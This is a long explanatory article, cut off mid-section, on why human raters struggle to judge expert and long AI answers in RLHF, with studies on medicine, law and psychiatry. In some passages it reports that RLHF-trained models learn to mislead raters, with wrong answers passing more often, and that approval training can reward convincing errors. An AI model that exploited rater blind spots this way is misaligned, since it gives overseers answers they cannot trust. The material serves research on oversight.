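# The limits of human raters in judging expert and long AI answers

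## How human ratings are collected and used

In human rating, people judge the answers that AI systems give. Companies that build chatbots use these judgments to train their models and to compare models by counting how often people prefer each model's answers. The people who judge are called raters or annotators. Raters with professional training in the subject of the answer are expert raters, and the rest are lay raters.

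People began using human ratings for tasks where nobody could write a formula for a good answer. Raters may be unable to tell whether an answer is right, especially when it is long or deals with medicine, law or advanced mathematics, but their ratings still go into the data.

### From a question to a trained model

Most developers use ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, using example questions with good answers. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

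A pairwise preference is a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same question. For example, a model might give two answers to a question that anyone can check: "A jacket costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" Answer A reads, in full, "100 dollars, because 80 is 80% of 100," which is right. Answer B has a heading and three numbered steps, but it adds 20% back onto the 80 dollars and arrives at 96. A rater with forty more pairs to judge sees B's careful layout, skims the steps, notices nothing wrong and picks B.

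Rating interfaces differ in how they record preferences. Lambert describes five- and eight-point scales on which raters mark which answer is better and by how much, though developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that a simple comparison may hide how strong a preference is. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time. This saves labour because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36.

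A rater's preference also depends on what they are told to look for. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may be incorrect, because the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong.

The reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered so that it outputs a single number for a question and an answer. To fit it to many thousands of choices they need a rule that connects scores with choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If the two answers have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers B is

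$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 0.9 and answer B a score of 2.0. The difference is 1.1, and e to the power 1.1 is about 3, so the predicted odds that a rater picks B are three to one, a probability of 75%. Scores of 10.9 and 12.0 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters.

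Fitting the model means reducing a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here the rater picked B, so the penalty is only 0.29. If the two scores were swapped, the model would have given B only 25%, the penalty would have been 1.39, and fitting would have raised B's score and lowered A's. The exact scale of the scores matters little. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order to improve a language model's outputs. The right order here is the one raters would choose, and the formula does not take into account what the jacket cost.

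In the last step, the language model writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues, like most developers, added a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. In production, developers repeat the cycle with new preferences and updated reward models, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats RLHF as a continuing process.

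One rater's mistake would have little effect among thousands of other choices. But if many raters make mistakes for the same reason, the reward model can learn that pattern. For example, if raters often pick answers with numbered steps, the model will give those answers higher scores, even when the arithmetic is wrong.

Developers no longer train models on human preferences alone. For mathematics and code, they now often use what Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. The jacket question would probably be checked this way today. Developers also use language models, called LLM judges, in place of human raters. Lambert reports that academic studies find preferences from models work about as well as human ones, but that the leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

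### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

The jacket example contains three quantities that are easy to confuse, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give each its own name and symbol in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Developers want true correctness, by which 100 dollars is right and 96 is wrong. They collect the approval of individual people working under time pressure, and the rater in the example approved 96. They then train the language model against the reward model's prediction of that approval, which also favoured 96.

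A rater may misjudge an answer, or the reward model may mispredict the rater's judgment. Better statistics and more data help reduce prediction errors but don't correct the rater's mistakes, since a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would also reproduce their errors.

Checking whether every answer is actually correct would take too long. Researchers take a gold label, the verdict they treat as correct, from a known answer, from tests, or from several experts working without a time limit. In the reading-comprehension dataset that Wen and colleagues used, each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments, so somewhat fewer words), and three to five people settled the correct choice with as much time as they wanted. InstructGPT's reward model drew on about 33,000 questions with at least four answers each, or at least 132,000 answers. If three experts had each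 spent half an hour on every answer, 132,000 answers would have taken them 198,000 hours in total, roughly a century of full-time work for one person. Even quick human approval takes too much work to collect at every step of training, which is why developers build a reward model.

Wen and colleagues also measured the gaps between the three quantities in one setting. Their raters, students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. The raters relied on simple tests of their own (an average of 2.4 per program in a pilot study), running the program on some input and looking at the output. The researchers therefore imitated a rater crudely with a rule that approved any program passing the two simplest tests in the official set. Actual raters' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with this rule, 0.63 with each other and 0.49 with true correctness, so the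 rule predicted raters' approval better than correctness did. This result is worrying, though it comes from a small group and a single task, and the rule was written by hand, whereas most developers would fit a reward model.

### Measuring how well raters do

The simplest measure of a rater is the share of their verdicts that match the gold label, but it can overstate how well they judge. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a rater who accepts every answer scores 90% without catching any of the 10 wrong ones.

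The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right. A rater who accepts every answer has a false positive rate of 100%. This rate matters most for training, because each false positive is a wrong answer that raters have endorsed. It doesn't depend only on the rater. Wen and colleagues found that it rose after the model was trained with RLHF.

Calculating a false positive rate requires gold labels, which ordinary rating projects seldom have. They can more easily compute inter-rater agreement, or how often raters give the same verdict. In the InstructGPT project, the raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of raters agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high given how complex the task was. Their reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training data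 72.4% of the time and the choices of other raters 69.6% of the time, about as well as one rater predicts another's choices.

Developers also use disagreement between annotators to filter training data. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, three to five annotators judged each pair of answers independently. Their disagreement could leave a pair with an overall preference of zero, as happened with 22% of the samples. NVIDIA excluded these pairs to avoid training on examples where the human preference was uncertain.

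Agreement among raters is still a different thing from being right. In the following invented example, two raters judge six answers.

| Answer | Gold label | Appearance | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | tidy | accepts | accepts |
| 2 | right | tidy | accepts | accepts |
| 3 | right | untidy | accepts | rejects |
| 4 | wrong | tidy | accepts | accepts |
| 5 | wrong | tidy | accepts | accepts |
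| 6 | wrong | untidy | rejects | rejects |

The raters agree on five answers of six, or 83%. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people who accept most answers will often agree by chance. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Rater 1 accepts five answers of six and Rater 2 accepts four, so we would expect 61% agreement by chance, and kappa is (0.83 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.57. Many researchers would call that moderate and carry on. Yet both raters accepted answers 4 and 5, which are wrong, and each has a false positive rate of 67%. If a third rater had the same habits, nobody would notice the problem, and a majority vote would accept the same two wrong answers.

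### Surface cues

Such shared errors can come from surface cues, like tidiness in the appearance column. A surface cue is a feature that a rater can see without checking the content. Other examples are length, layout, a confident tone and the number of citations.

Everybody relies on cues of this kind. A traveller looking for dinner in an unfamiliar town can't taste the food beforehand, so they choose a full restaurant over an empty one, and in most towns a full room does go with better cooking. Cue validity is how strongly a cue goes with real quality in a given set of restaurants or answers, and cue weight is how strongly the cue influences a person's judgment. People can give a cue a lot of weight even where its validity is low. Restaurants next to a railway station, for example, fill up because of the trains, so a traveller who relies on the crowd as much there as elsewhere is less likely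 to find the better food.

A rater with three minutes and no background in the subject can reasonably use layout as a cue if tidier answers are more often right. Suppose that in pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the tidier answer is right 70% of the time. A rater who cannot check the content at all would score 50% by guessing and 70% by choosing the tidier answer.

A cue starts to do harm when raters give it more weight than its validity justifies. In the table, two of the four tidy answers and one of the two untidy answers are right, so tidiness has no validity there. Yet Rater 2 accepts every tidy answer and rejects every untidy one. Raters seldom learn that they have made this mistake, because rating jobs rarely come with gold labels. A cue's validity can also fall while raters keep giving it the same weight. This happens with tidiness once a model has learned to lay out all its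 answers tidily, because its wrong answers are then as tidy as its right ones.

### Who rates

The raters in early RLHF projects were mostly contractors from general labour platforms. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 through Upwork and Scale AI after testing them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful output. Knowledge of medicine or law was not among the test's stated aims. Many of the questions came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters had to guess what a stranger had wanted. Large developers still buy much of their preference data from specialised vendors. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with long written instructions and weekly deliveries, and with more data discarded from the early batches than from later ones.

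Ordinary users also rate answers. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked them to choose, and many chat interfaces have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users know better than any contractor what they meant by a question, but they often ask because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to judge the one they get. Wen and colleagues also point out that these votes frequently come from untrained, anonymous people who spend perhaps a minute on them.

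Professionals are now a large group among raters. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN article by Gold from February 2026, describes the work of Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She is one of tens of thousands of experts working with Mercor, a company that manages this work for AI developers and pays some of the experts hundreds of dollars an hour. Chiao draws her questions from cases in her own practice. She words some as a patient would, such as whether a child with a cough or a fever should see a doctor, and others in the jargon of an intake form. When an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe to her, she writes what would make it safe and accurate.

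Mercor's experts mark answers against a rubric, a list of specific criteria, which they draw up after consulting others in their field. A rubric replaces the question of which answer is better with many narrower questions. Lambert reproduces a rubric with ten criteria for a request that a museum curator might make. Anyone can check the first criterion, that the answer names exactly five artefacts, by counting. Another criterion is that the answer communicates its information accurately, and listing this in a rubric doesn't make it easier to judge. In training, developers commonly have an LLM judge apply the rubric, so the human expertise goes into the criteria rather than the marking.

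Software engineers are the experts Mercor hires most, followed by people in finance, medicine and law. The company also recruited comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write rubrics that would make a model funnier. They found that people differ over what is funny, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, now thinks writing these rubrics requires experts who know how humour varies from place to place.

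## Why a rater without expertise misses errors

Developers hire professionals as raters because most of checking an answer requires knowing the subject. A rater has to split the answer into claims, know or find out whether each is true, follow the reasoning that connects them, and notice what the answer leaves out. A lay rater can go wrong at any of these steps, even with a short answer about an everyday subject.

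### Checking an answer about garlic

Suppose someone asks whether they can store peeled garlic in olive oil, and a model replies: "Yes. Put the cloves in a clean jar and cover them with oil. Garlic is acidic enough to keep without vinegar. Mould cannot grow without air and the oil keeps air out, so bacteria cannot grow either."

Following this advice could kill someone. Garlic is not acidic enough to keep this way, and the bacteria that cause botulism, a rare but serious form of food poisoning, grow well without air. The answer also leaves out the most important advice, which is to keep the jar in the fridge and use the garlic within a few days.

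A lay rater may take the sentence about vinegar for background, like the sentence about the clean jar, and not see that it is worth checking. Someone who knows about preserving food would check it, because acidity largely decides whether a sealed jar is safe.

Suppose the rater checks it anyway. A web search shows that garlic has a pH of about 6, and anything below 7 counts as acidic, so the claim seems to hold. But the bacteria stop growing only below a pH of about 4.6. A rater who doesn't know about this limit won't look for it, so the search makes them surer of a false claim. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, observed this effect when they gave people without expertise long answers from a version of GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. Afterwards the participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

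A lay rater is most likely to catch the bad inference, because the flaw is visible in the text. A careful reader doesn't need to know any microbiology to object that what is true of mould may not be true of bacteria. But a reader who vaguely remembers that living things need air may accept the inference without noticing it.

The missing advice about the fridge is harder to catch, since there is no sentence to check. The rater has to know what a good answer would contain, and a lay rater doesn't. Seeing a second answer helps only if it mentions the fridge.

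### What an approval is worth

Mistakes like these raise the false positive rate. To see what this does to the approved answers, let p be the share of all answers that are correct, h the share of correct answers that raters accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. Raters then accept a share ph of all answers correctly and a share (1 − p)f wrongly, so the proportion of approved answers that are correct is

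$$\frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers, of which 750 are correct, and accept 90% of the correct ones, or 675. If they also accept 10% of the 250 wrong answers, 25 errors get through and 96% of the approved answers are correct. If they accept 40% of the wrong answers, 100 errors get through and 87% of the approved answers are correct.

A false positive rate of 40% is plausible. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story they could not read, with help from a consultant who could. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. Those consultants were trying to deceive, so the figure shows what can happen but is not an estimate for ordinary ratings.

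The next table uses the same formula, with h at 90% throughout, and adds a set of harder questions that the model gets right only 30% of the time.

| Correct before rating | Correct among approved, f = 10% | f = 40% | f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| 30% | 79% | 49% | 30% |

An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by h/f. Raters who accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones multiply the odds by nine. If they accept 90% of both, the odds don't change and the ratings add nothing. On difficult subjects, the model can make more mistakes while the raters catch fewer of them. In the table, that could lower the chance that an approved answer is correct from 96% to 49%.

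Results can also look good when raters add nothing. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that some of the original gains may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise going along with the model. A rater who does this accepts every wrong answer outside their own knowledge, and the results look good only because the model is usually right.

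### Can a web search replace expertise?

In 2023 Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, then other experts in the same field and skilled people from outside it tried to answer them, as one of GPQA's creators later described in a post on an NYU site. The other experts agreed with the question's author 65% of the time. The non-experts could use the web, had large bonuses for correct answers and averaged over 35 minutes per question. They scored 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a catalogue of AI tests. Guessing among the four options would have given them 25%.

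The experts' 65% looks low partly because some of the questions were bad. In a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question's author, the expert's own comments revealed a slip, and counting these cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The post's author expects that many of the remaining disagreements come from mistakes or ambiguities in the questions, so the gold label is uncertain on questions this hard.

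GPQA tested how well people answer questions, though, while raters grade existing answers, which can be much easier. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 times 97 is right. A written answer also gives the rater specific claims to look up. On the other hand, it may mislead the rater with a fluent argument for a wrong conclusion, which GPQA's non-experts did not have to read.

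Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a test closer to grading. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development that few people know well, such as mirror life. In one condition, they then questioned a capable AI model that argued for one of the statements, sometimes the false one. This did not help them find the truth, as their accuracy did not meaningfully change (51.25% before and 48.75% after). The starting accuracy is a poor measure of what people know, because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with the wrong belief about the topic. Ordinary chatbots are right more often than this one, which had to defend the false statement when assigned it, so trusting them would work better than it did here.

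The 34% figure is therefore not the accuracy of a lay rater. But GPQA does show that half an hour, a search engine and a financial incentive do little to make up for not knowing a difficult subject, and the experiments on judging are consistent with that.

Experts may increasingly be in the same position as raters without expertise. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% on a 198-question subset, against a human expert baseline of 69.7%, according to December 2025 results on UK Government BEIS's *GPQA* page. Such a model's remaining errors are probably concentrated on questions that many experts would also get wrong.

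### What experts look for

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts with at least a bachelor's degree in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing or history, and asked them which of two long answers was better and why. The experts made 260 judgments on 140 pairs and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Some answers came from people on Reddit and others from a version of GPT-3.

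The researchers compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks and had rated answers for an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and six of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers more often based their choice on whether an answer was concise or gave specific details, both of which a person can judge without knowing the subject. The most common deciding factor for both groups was how easy the answer was to understand.

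These differences match the steps where the garlic rater had trouble. One expert noticed that an answer about blood clots wrongly credited blood thinners with breaking them up. Another preferred the more complete of two answers about baldness, but pointed out that both had left out genetics. A rater who only compared the two answers could not have found that gap. The comparison between the groups is rough, however, because they rated answers to different questions. The crowdworkers' explanations were also optional and only about a third as long, so they would be expected to mention fewer things.

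The experts often disagreed with each other as well. Two experts judging the same pair of answers made the same choice about 80% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Three of the fields had only one expert, so agreement could not be measured there. Xu and colleagues do not treat the disagreement as error, because one expert may prefer a complete answer and another a clear one without either missing anything. They conclude that asking for a single overall preference is the wrong approach, and recommend separate judgments of accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding.

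### Raters who have no settled opinion

Bad ratings can come from missing knowledge, but also from a rater who knows enough and doesn't make the effort, or who has no settled opinion to report. These cases look the same in the data, because a guess, a careless click and a considered judgment are each recorded as one rating.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have neglected the last possibility. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions about which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times, and found little connection between them on several issues. Other people form an opinion only when asked, based on whatever is on their mind.

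To look for this in AI ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset, for people who had scored the same answer to the same question more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person had given a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers concluded that in 25 of the cases the rater had no real preference. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Nobody asked the raters why their scores had changed, so these explanations are interpretations. Because the 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, they don't show how common the problem is.

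In a second dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful various requests were, and some of the requests meant the same thing in different words. The same person's scores for such requests were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons, but differed by more than 30 points in 17%. Carelessness doesn't fully explain these inconsistencies, which persisted among raters who had passed attention checks. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. The researchers don't claim that the new verdicts are better, and it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

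Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method from psychology to test how firmly raters hold their choices. In the original experiments, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one before asking them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

Wu asked 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. Four times per person, Wu swapped in the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had picked a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The swapped-in answer described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate."

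The raters let 91% of the swaps pass without objection, but they were probably better than this suggests. In 34.5% of the swaps, the person's explanation fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they still remembered something of their choice. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the substitute, and most of the others were too vague to trace to either answer. Some participants didn't object at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Ordinary rating platforms also don't swap answers. The experiment shows how easily people let go of a choice, which is a reason to doubt that they had much of an opinion, but it doesn't show that their original choice was wrong.

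### What pay, time and training can fix

Neither more pay nor more time reliably makes up for a rater's missing knowledge. More pay can increase effort if the employer ties it to accuracy, and more time lets a willing rater check more claims and sometimes find a missing fact. But GPQA's non-experts had both and still did far worse than the experts.

Training raters in the subject solves this problem, but for most subjects it takes years. Short courses can work where the errors are predictable. An hour on preserving food would be enough for a rater to catch the error in the garlic answer, but wouldn't help with the next question, about wiring a shed.

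None of these gives a person an opinion about a chatbot's greeting. Employers could instead let raters say they have no preference, and repeat a few questions to find out which ratings are stable. Clearer instructions help with a related problem described by Ghafouri and colleagues, where one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Repeating questions would not reveal this difference, because each rater may answer consistently.

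A factual question, such as whether the garlic is safe, has a right answer whatever the rater thinks. But a rater who doesn't know enough to tell which of two answers is right may have no settled opinion, and has to choose on some other basis. In that case, more training in the subject would fix both the missing knowledge and the unsettled opinion.

### Are AI answers credence goods?

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where the seller knows more than the buyer. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. This extended an earlier classification, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates with everyday purchases. Buyers already know what petrol is like, can inspect clothes in the shop, and find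 out about a wine by drinking it.

After a repair, a driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) distinguish between sellers doing too little, doing too much, and charging for work they never did. Customers who know the subject seem to fare better. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations.

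An AI answer resembles a credence good when the rater lacks expertise. The user relies on the model both to determine what they need and to supply it, as a car owner relies on a mechanic. The garlic answer did too little because it gave a recipe without the warning the user needed. But the comparison doesn't apply to every answer. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, and a food scientist would recognise the garlic answer as dangerous on first reading.

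The rater gets less feedback than the driver, who at least learns whether the car starts. The rater doesn't follow the advice about storing garlic, and never hears what happened to the person who did. A dishonest mechanic also knows that the old part was fine, whereas a model may simply be wrong. But training on approval rewards whatever raters accept, so it can favour convincing errors even when nobody intends to deceive.

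The standard remedies are harder to apply to AI answers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can keep sellers honest under certain conditions, one of which is that customers can verify which treatment they received or the law makes sellers liable for doing too little. A customer can check a car repair, for instance, by asking the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. The closest equivalent for an AI answer is to ask for sources or working, which helps only if the rater can judge them. Liability depends on someone observing a bad result, and by then the rater's approval may already be in the training data.

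*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), which applies the theory of credence goods to generative AI, reports that markets for these goods tend to work better than the theory predicts, partly because human experts are more honest than pure self-interest would make them. It leaves open how honest language models are when they have strong incentives to cheat.

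## Judging medical and legal answers

People now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to take to doctors and lawyers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions. Even a physician judging such an answer often knows almost nothing about the patient, whereas a lawyer can at least read the case that an answer cites.

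### What makes a medical answer hard to judge

Suppose someone writes that they have a bad headache and asks whether they can take ibuprofen. The model replies that they can, repeats the dose on the packet, and suggests rest and water. This is good advice for most people who ask, and a lay rater would probably approve it.

A physician would first want to know whether the person takes blood thinners or has kidney disease, because either can make ibuprofen dangerous and the question doesn't mention them. Pregnancy matters too. US regulators used to warn against ibuprofen from about the 30th week, but in 2020 they changed this to about the 20th. A physician who missed the change could approve an outdated answer. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that models can also repeat old advice, because their training data includes outdated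 guidelines.

The answer also didn't include a question about how the headache began. A headache that reaches full strength within about a minute can mean bleeding in the brain, which is rare but often fatal. As with the missing fridge advice in the garlic answer, a lay rater has no sentence to object to. Experience wouldn't teach them to look for the omission either. If one in 1,000 people who ask this question had such a bleed, a rater who followed up 100 of them would have about a 90% chance of finding none.

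A patient may overlook a warning in an answer. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected a patient's false assumption. In three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less. For example, when a patient asks how to tell whether a dangerous diet is working, a model may warn against the diet and then explain what to monitor. A rater who only checks for the warning would pass this answer, but might not if they considered what the patient will do next.

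### Lay trust in inaccurate medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether laypeople can tell good medical advice from bad. They had the language model GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on HealthTap, an online health service. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and the other 44%, for which most of the physicians had chosen maybe or no, as low accuracy.

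One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema. The doctor said no, because this condition usually comes from a collapsed lung, and the treatment is a tube that drains the air. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Surgeons use the operation for emphysema, which is a different disease with a similar name. A layperson could easily mistake GPT-3's answer for sensible caution.

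In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They said whether each answer was valid, and rated it in other ways on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of the answers | Called valid | Trustworthy | Complete | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

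The participants called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, but also 87% of the inaccurate ones, so their approval was not much use. Across the 150 AI answers, approval at these rates would raise the chance that an answer is accurate only from 56% to 58%.

The 87% is not quite a false positive rate, because an answer could count as low accuracy without any physician saying it was wrong. Some of the low-accuracy labels may also reflect the physicians' bias against AI. Three of the four also rated doctors' answers, knowing which answers came from AI, and gave the AI answers lower scores. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the doctors. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups were different people.

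GPT-3 is also very old now. Its answers averaged about 40 words, and the participants were only imagining themselves as the patient. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from more recent chatbots, and the laypeople again rated everything favourably, with little difference between models. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians scored them as more accurate and complete. For Gemini, lay trust rose with the physicians' accuracy scores. The sample is too small to say much about either model, but the results give no sign that better chatbots have made laypeople more discerning.

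Shekar and colleagues also asked 98 other people to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and their guesses were right about half the time. People do much better when the answers look different. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians' and ChatGPT's advice on medicines, evaluators recognised at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers. Those answers had a median length of 186 words, against 77 for the physicians', so evaluators may have recognised them by their length. A rater who recognised the author would still not know from that whether the advice was right.

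### How often physicians agree

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses an LLM judge to mark models' answers to health questions against criteria that physicians approved. To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians decide whether particular answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the answer-criterion pairs.

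This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians judged that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time and so would agree in about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is just under 0.4. Borgohain and Mariathas report that in OpenAI's own analysis, physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and the LLM judge agreed with physicians about as often.

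The disagreement did not come from a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven most unusual ones, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no clear difference in the rate between any two medical specialties.

Missing information made more difference. Other physicians had labelled some of the questions by how much uncertainty they contained. The raters disagreed in 28% of cases where a question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, but in only 13% where the facts were clear and the medicine was uncertain, the same rate as where there was no uncertainty. In the headache example, one physician may picture a healthy adult and approve the answer, while another thinks of a pregnant woman and rejects it. If both knew who was asking, they might agree. But the labels explained only about 3% of the variation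 in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

Some of the disagreement among the HealthBench physicians may be due to chance. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For samples with atypia, a borderline finding between healthy tissue and cancer, they matched their own earlier verdict only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves.

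### Psychiatrists rating mental-health answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, looked more closely at why experts differ. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and how severe any harm from it might be. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of each score and practised together for 90 minutes beforehand.

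Their agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, was 0.269 overall and ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. Researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists differed most over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least over those about ADHD, though the gap was only about 0.14 of a point on the five-point scale.

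Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly the reply explained the limits of a chatbot. Krippendorff's alpha, on which zero means no more agreement than chance, was −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2.

In interviews afterwards, the strict psychiatrist said they gave high marks only when the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one, who cared most about whether a reply could hurt someone, thought it was enough if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The third worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never try again. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different but reasonable clinical philosophies, and that better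 instructions would not remove the disagreement.

The evidence for this is strong on boundaries, where the strict psychiatrist's scores fit the explanation, but weaker elsewhere. People can explain a judgment with reasoning they didn't use to make it, as Wu's raters did when they defended answers they had not chosen. With only three psychiatrists, the study also can't show how common each philosophy is.

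The negative alpha is also less serious than it sounds. Alpha would be negative if one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, even though they would not disagree about which of two replies was better. Much of the disagreement on boundaries is of this kind. It matters a lot to a developer deciding whether a reply is good enough to release, but less to one collecting pairwise preferences.

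### Is expert disagreement error?

A majority verdict makes a good gold label if experts disagree because each makes occasional, unrelated mistakes. If each physician judges an answer correctly 80% of the time, the majority of a panel of three will be right 90% of the time, and the majority of a panel of five 94%.

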